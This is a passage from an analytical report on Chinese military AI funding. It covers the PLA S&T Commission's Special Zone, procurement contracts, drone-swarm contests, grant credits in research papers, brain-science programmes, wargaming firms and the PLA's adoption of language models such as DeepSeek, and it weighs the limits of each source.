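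CSET also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for and state-owned enterprises won 63%, which suggests fairly even competition. The comparison is limited because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the win rates leave out losses by companies that finished fourth or lower.

The label "nontraditional" is also generous. The leading company in this group, iFlytek Digital, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company that has worked on state surveillance. Counting it as nontraditional makes newcomers look more important than they are. iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts included one for a decision-support system. CSET did not classify the organizations with a single contract, many of which may be small private firms, and this omission makes newcomers look less important than they are.

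The data also excludes classified purchases, lacks a set of notices from early 2023, and has no contract value for about a quarter of the awards. CSET studied the suppliers, so its figures do not show which contracts, if any, came from the S&T Commission, or whether the rapid response teams helped any of these companies win work.

A few organizations appear in both the contests and the contracts. The Institute of Automation, which had organized the 2019 target-recognition contest with the Special Zone's experts, won five contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for audio-processing algorithms and one for distinguishing magnetic signals. Clay's article names the 28th Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, also known as the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, as a supporter of the joint-operations contest. That institute also won five contracts, including one worth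 $5.1 million for a big-data information system. Both were already major research institutes, so they might well have won these contracts without the contests.

### Requests and contests after 2020

The rapid response teams seem to have continued after de La Bruyère's list ends, since the Nanchang guide from May 2022 describes their channel as open to applications all year. But nobody appears to have published a comparable list of later requests. In November 2022 深圳市国防科技工业办公室, Shenzhen's defence industry office, asked for project ideas for the following year and listed artificial intelligence algorithms, control software and unmanned systems first among eight fields. This was a municipal call, so it doesn't show what the Shenzhen rapid response team wanted.

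Contests are better documented. CSET's survey covers 14 PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 and 18 contests reported in Chinese news. CSET says that more than half of those 18 focused on drones and counter-drone measures, but it labels only eight as concerning unmanned systems of any kind. Even so, the notices show a clear interest in using drone swarms against other swarms. The rules of the 2023 "Game of Huashan" contest called for small drones to intercept, surround and strike targets together, using only live data on the targets' positions. Another 2023 notice described existing counter-swarm systems as slow to react, not autonomous enough and poor at handling many targets at once.

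According to the notice for a 2025 contest on cooperation between air, surface and underwater vehicles, a project group on cross-domain swarms would develop promising technology after the contest, during the 15th Five-Year Plan, and advanced equipment would get priority in a fast-track purchasing process. The follow-up funding makes this contest stronger evidence of a research programme than a one-off event with a prize would be.

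In the most recent example, 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, a research institute under the industry ministry, sent seven universities with close defence ties an advance notice of a contest, *关于举办2026新域新质创新大赛的预通知* (2026). The contest's fields include artificial intelligence and unmanned and counter-unmanned systems. The ministry supervises the contest, and the city of Qingdao co-hosts it.

CSET does not list the Special Zone as a host of any contest it surveyed. The Special Zone may have stopped organizing public contests after 2020, or CSET's searches may have missed them. The PLA also often hides the host's identity in its notices with phrases such as "a certain unit". One 2024 notice, for a contest on intelligent technology in cities, gives the host only as the office of a major engineering project and replaces part of the contest's name with the letters "XXXX". The subject resembles that of the Special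 Zone's urban contests, but that is not enough to identify the host.

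## What research papers and university records show

The hosts of military contests can hide their names, but researchers normally name their funders in a grant credit, a line in a paper or on a staff page that often includes a project number. In a typical example, *无人机集群的干扰管理* (2025), a review of interference in drone swarms, credits key project 62331027 of the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main civilian funder of basic research.

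A funding credit in a paper links a project to the Special Zone only if it names the Special Zone (国防科技创新特区). A credit to the S&T Commission (军委科技委) is evidence only of a link to the parent body, which also runs other programmes. Project numbers help because researchers tend to repeat them in every paper from the same grant, so outsiders can collect the papers and work out roughly what the funder wanted. Working out what the funder wanted is the least reliable step, because researchers often credit several grants in one paper without explaining which paid for what, and some credit a grant that has little to do with the paper.

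### Blurred names and blank titles

Funders' names are not always reliable. OAPEN's *National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Fund* (2023), a funder record in a library of open-access books, lists the Special Zone's project as another name for a fund of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy is civilian and the Special Zone is military, so the record has probably merged two funders with similar names. Anyone who relied on it would attribute the academy's research to the Special Zone, or the reverse. Still, a library would have little reason to keep the record unless a funding acknowledgment had used one of the names, so publications that name the Special Zone probably exist.

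Money connected to the S&T Commission can also appear under another name. The 173 Plan fund in the Nanchang guide mainly supports researchers under 45, for up to three years. Key projects receive 2 million to 3 million yuan and ordinary ones up to 1 million. A young academic with such a grant might credit only the "173 Plan", so a search for the Commission's name would miss the paper.

Defence funders probably support the same work less often than the long funding credits in some papers suggest. In its 2018 call for basic research, SASTIND told applicants to coordinate with civilian and military programmes and to apply through a single channel, to avoid duplicate funding. If other defence funders enforce similar rules, a paper that credits two of them probably draws on two separate projects.

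Many staff pages name the funder but not the subject. Central South University's *主持军队预研项目”XX技术研究“,已结题* (2021) lists a completed military project on "XX technology". The amount is 59.9, presumably in units of 10,000 yuan (about 600,000 yuan in total). The page gives the approval date as 25 March 2021, the day the entry went online, which can't be right because the project had already finished. The funder is the early-stage research programme of the former General Armament Department, which ceased to exist in January 2016, so the work may be years older than the page suggests.

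The entry for the S&T Commission's project at a mining university, approved in December 2025, is even less informative. It has a number, 2025-15918, and the label "GF", a common abbreviation for national defence (*guofang*), but no topic. The researcher belongs to a school of information and control engineering, so the project could involve unmanned vehicles, but also sensors, industrial control or communications, and it can't be counted as an artificial intelligence project.

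Secret projects may leave no public record, so the published papers are a skewed sample. They probably overrepresent basic theory and reviews of foreign research, which are easier to clear for release than details of a working weapon.

### Decision support and the survey of DARPA

*美国数据智能领域国防预研布局分析* (2020), by Liu Lingqi, Qin Hao and two colleagues, reviews ten American DARPA programmes in "data intelligence", meaning the use of machine learning and data mining to make predictions and decisions. A note on the first page clearly credits the S&T Commission's strategic pilot plan (战略先导计划), project XM2019CX1022, but does not connect the plan to the Special Zone. The four authors came from Tsinghua University, the PLA's National Defense University and a research academy of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group.

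The team worked from DARPA's published budget documents and chose ten programmes by their funding, core technology and duration. Five concern the foundations of artificial intelligence and five concern its use alongside people. By the survey's figures, DARPA spent $202 million on the first category in the 2019 fiscal year and requested $257 million for 2021, a rise of 27%. The figure for the second category rose from $105 million to $193 million, or 84%. Liu and colleagues concluded that DARPA was paying close attention to combining human and machine intelligence and would keep increasing its spending on this.

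Several of the ten programmes address problems that a commander's software would have to solve. One was meant to produce competing explanations of events from noisy, contradictory or deliberately deceptive reports, so that planners do not settle on a single explanation too early. Another, on explainable artificial intelligence, was for developing systems that could explain their conclusions to military users. A third was for finding ways to check that machines that keep learning will still behave safely in uncertain conditions. Chinese researchers raised much the same concerns about trust and testing in the journals that Bresnick reviewed.

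The survey contains some careless errors in its figures. Its table of programmes gives the unit as ten thousand dollars, which would put the cost of the explainability programme at about $817,000 over four years. The figures only make sense in millions. The text also assigns $409 million of artificial intelligence spending to 2021, while the budget table lists it under 2020. These errors do not invalidate the comparison between the two categories, but the survey summarises public documents and is not an intelligence assessment.

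Liu and colleagues write that Chinese military artificial intelligence has weak core code and frequent flaws in its algorithms, and that adaptive learning, hybrid intelligence and swarm intelligence are not yet ready for a major advance. They recommend that China concentrate basic research on intelligent chips and control algorithms for autonomous platforms, and plan early for advanced neural-network chips so that the United States and Europe cannot restrict the supply. They also recommend combining unmanned equipment with information networks in new ways.

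The survey does not show that the S&T Commission acted on this advice. An official could use the same list of ten programmes to decide what to copy, or to avoid areas where the Americans were already ahead. The project also produced no decision-support software that anyone could test.

Tsinghua is the best lead for research on how people and machines work together. Kania (2020), in *Minds at War*, an article on the PLA's interest in cognitive science and biotechnology, reports that the university was studying human-machine interaction with money from the S&T Commission. The subject could cover anything from a better display to a system in which officers and software plan together, so it is only loosely related to decision support. A military intelligence laboratory built at Tsinghua for the Commission would be a much closer tie, but a research grant is not evidence that one exists.

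### Expert groups and brain science

Kania also reports that the S&T Commission oversees expert groups of leading scientists on subjects including biotechnology and "human-machine fusion intelligence". The latter combines human judgement with machine processing, in some versions through a direct connection to the brain. Liu Guozhi, then the Commission's chair, called such hybrid intelligence the highest form intelligence would take in future. The subject therefore had support at the top of the Commission, although an expert group might only give advice.

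Kania names Zhou Jin, a researcher in brain science and neural engineering at the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, as a contributor to a related Commission expert group on psychological warfare and cognitive technology. This group may share members with the Special Zone's own expert group, which co-organized the four contests, but the groups' names alone are not enough to confirm this. Kania also mentions a Commission plan and fund for cutting-edge technologies, a description that fits either the Special Zone or the 173 Plan.

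The evidence of funding is better for brain science. According to Kania, the S&T Commission was funding an interdisciplinary biology programme with projects on military brain science, systems modelled on living things, biological materials and human enhancement. She writes that the Commission also "appears" to have launched a separate military brain science project alongside the China Brain Project, the national programme planned for 2016 to 2030.

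Brain-inspired computing is only a small part of this field. PLA writers distinguish between imitating the brain, using it to control machines, enhancing it, and interfering with an enemy's. Only the first is brain-inspired computing, in which engineers model chips and algorithms on nerve cells. Many of these chips pass brief pulses between artificial neurons and do little work when their input doesn't change, which could save power on a small drone. PLA writers expect the chips to help make weapons more autonomous. The Commission's programme on systems modelled on living things is weak evidence that it funded brain-inspired computing, because such systems might include these chips but could equally be robots that move like animals.

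Much of the work that Kania describes is about controlling machines. A team at the National University of Defense Technology uses electrical signals from the scalp to operate a robot, a computer or a vehicle. By 2020 the team had been working on such brain-computer interfaces for more than 20 years, so neither the Special Zone nor the present S&T Commission can have started the work. At the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, Wang Changyong studies both scalp recordings and implants in macaques. A chip called "Brain Talker", from Tianjin University and the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, decodes brain signals, though it could easily be mistaken for brain-inspired computing.

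Another defence body, SASTIND, shared the S&T Commission's interest in the brain. It made "brain-machine intelligence" and related biology one of the six themes of its 2018 call, and expected the larger projects to deliver prototypes, software or technical standards. A paper on military brain research could therefore have been funded by SASTIND, the Commission or a university, and only its funding acknowledgement would show which. No acknowledgement found so far links a particular brain-inspired chip or algorithm to the Special Zone, although Chinese journals may contain some under 类脑, the usual term for the field.

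### Swarms

The subject of a swarm paper reveals little about who funded it. The 2025 review of interference in swarms covers a problem that also worries PLA writers, but a civilian foundation funded the review, which presents swarms as tools for surveying land, delivering goods and mapping disasters. It sorts the causes into electromagnetic interference, faulty or conflicting sensor data, and changes in weather and terrain, and it proposes ways to manage them in communication, sensing and control.

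The same foundation funded a project with a more military title at Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing. The university's page describes the project as autonomous control of drone swarms in "adversarial environments", using methods modelled on animal groups. The page gives the full title, whereas Central South University's page has only "XX". Researchers can evidently use openly declared civilian funding for work on contested airspace.

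A civilian funding credit can also hide a military connection. In 2024 a centre under the education ministry and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a national scientific society, offered universities a second round of grants for unmanned swarms. The topics included formation control, shared situational awareness, networking and task planning. Each project would receive support worth 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, with 50,000 to 250,000 yuan in research money and the rest in hardware and software. Applicants who chose a set topic had to use a specified simulation platform.

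The society provides technical support for these grants and has closer ties to the PLA than its academic status suggests. Wang Hsiu-wen (2025), in *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a chapter for Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, reports that PLA Unit 93216 chairs the society's council. The unit does research for the air force's communication networks. However, the grants do not come from the S&T Commission, and having a military chair does not mean that every student project is weapons research.

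None of these three swarm projects can be traced to the S&T Commission or the Special Zone. Swarm papers that credit either funder may well exist, and the obvious way to look for them is to search Chinese journals for either funder's name together with 集群 ("swarm").

### Who works on wargaming and language models now

Computer wargaming is closely related to decision support, and its two main kinds have different purposes. Hsieh Pei-shiue (2023) explains that computer-assisted wargames grew out of board games and mostly train people to make decisions. In modelling and simulation, analysts run mathematical models that include chance and use the resulting statistics to compare plans and deployments. Both rely on computer-generated forces. Hsieh writes that China has invested heavily in such systems. A 2026 article in Taiwan's navy journal urged Taiwan to build its own platforms in response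 and to give commanders decision aids that work under pressure.

Private firms now do a good deal of this work. Wang Hsiu-wen lists 华戍防务 (Huashu Defence), which sells a joint-operations simulation called "Mozi" and a platform for training software agents to play it. 华如科技 (Huaru Technology) supplies the PLA with simulations of combined sea and air operations, and has added planning and training products built on a military language model. In 2024 the authorities banned Huaru, a leading supplier, from military procurement for three years over improper bidding. Both firms sit on the council of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, which runs a national wargaming competition. Wang thinks council members can learn early what the military wants and gain an advantage in later purchases.

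Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have spread quickly through the same market. Wang Hsiu-wen describes ChatBIT, a military chatbot that PLA researchers built on Llama, a freely available model from the American company Meta. Wang also describes the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek in running PLA hospitals. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found military procurement documents that show the PLA adopting DeepSeek and similar Chinese systems. The PLA experts they cite want to use DeepSeek throughout the chain from surveillance to command, which would be much harder than using it in hospital administration.

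Arms companies are also putting language models into vehicles. A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) drew on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It describes the P60, a military vehicle that state-owned Norinco unveiled in February 2025. DeepSeek powers the vehicle, which can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Although the P60 shows what a state arms company can build, it isn't evidence of what the S&T Commission funds.

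Only one company in Wang Hsiu-wen's tables, 渊亭科技 (Yuanting Technology), has a stated link to the S&T Commission. Founded in Xiamen in 2014, it sells military language models, tools that map relationships between facts, and software for training several agents at once. Its products in 2025 included a research assistant and a machine with preinstalled software for analysing military intelligence. The Commission is one of its customers, along with the Equipment Development Department, the army, navy and air force, and several arms companies.

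Wang Hsiu-wen compiled the tables from brokerage reports, company websites and other public material. The customer list gives no contract, date or product for the S&T Commission. It also includes the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA dissolved in April 2024, so some of the sales probably happened before then. The Commission may have bought an early database tool rather than a language model.
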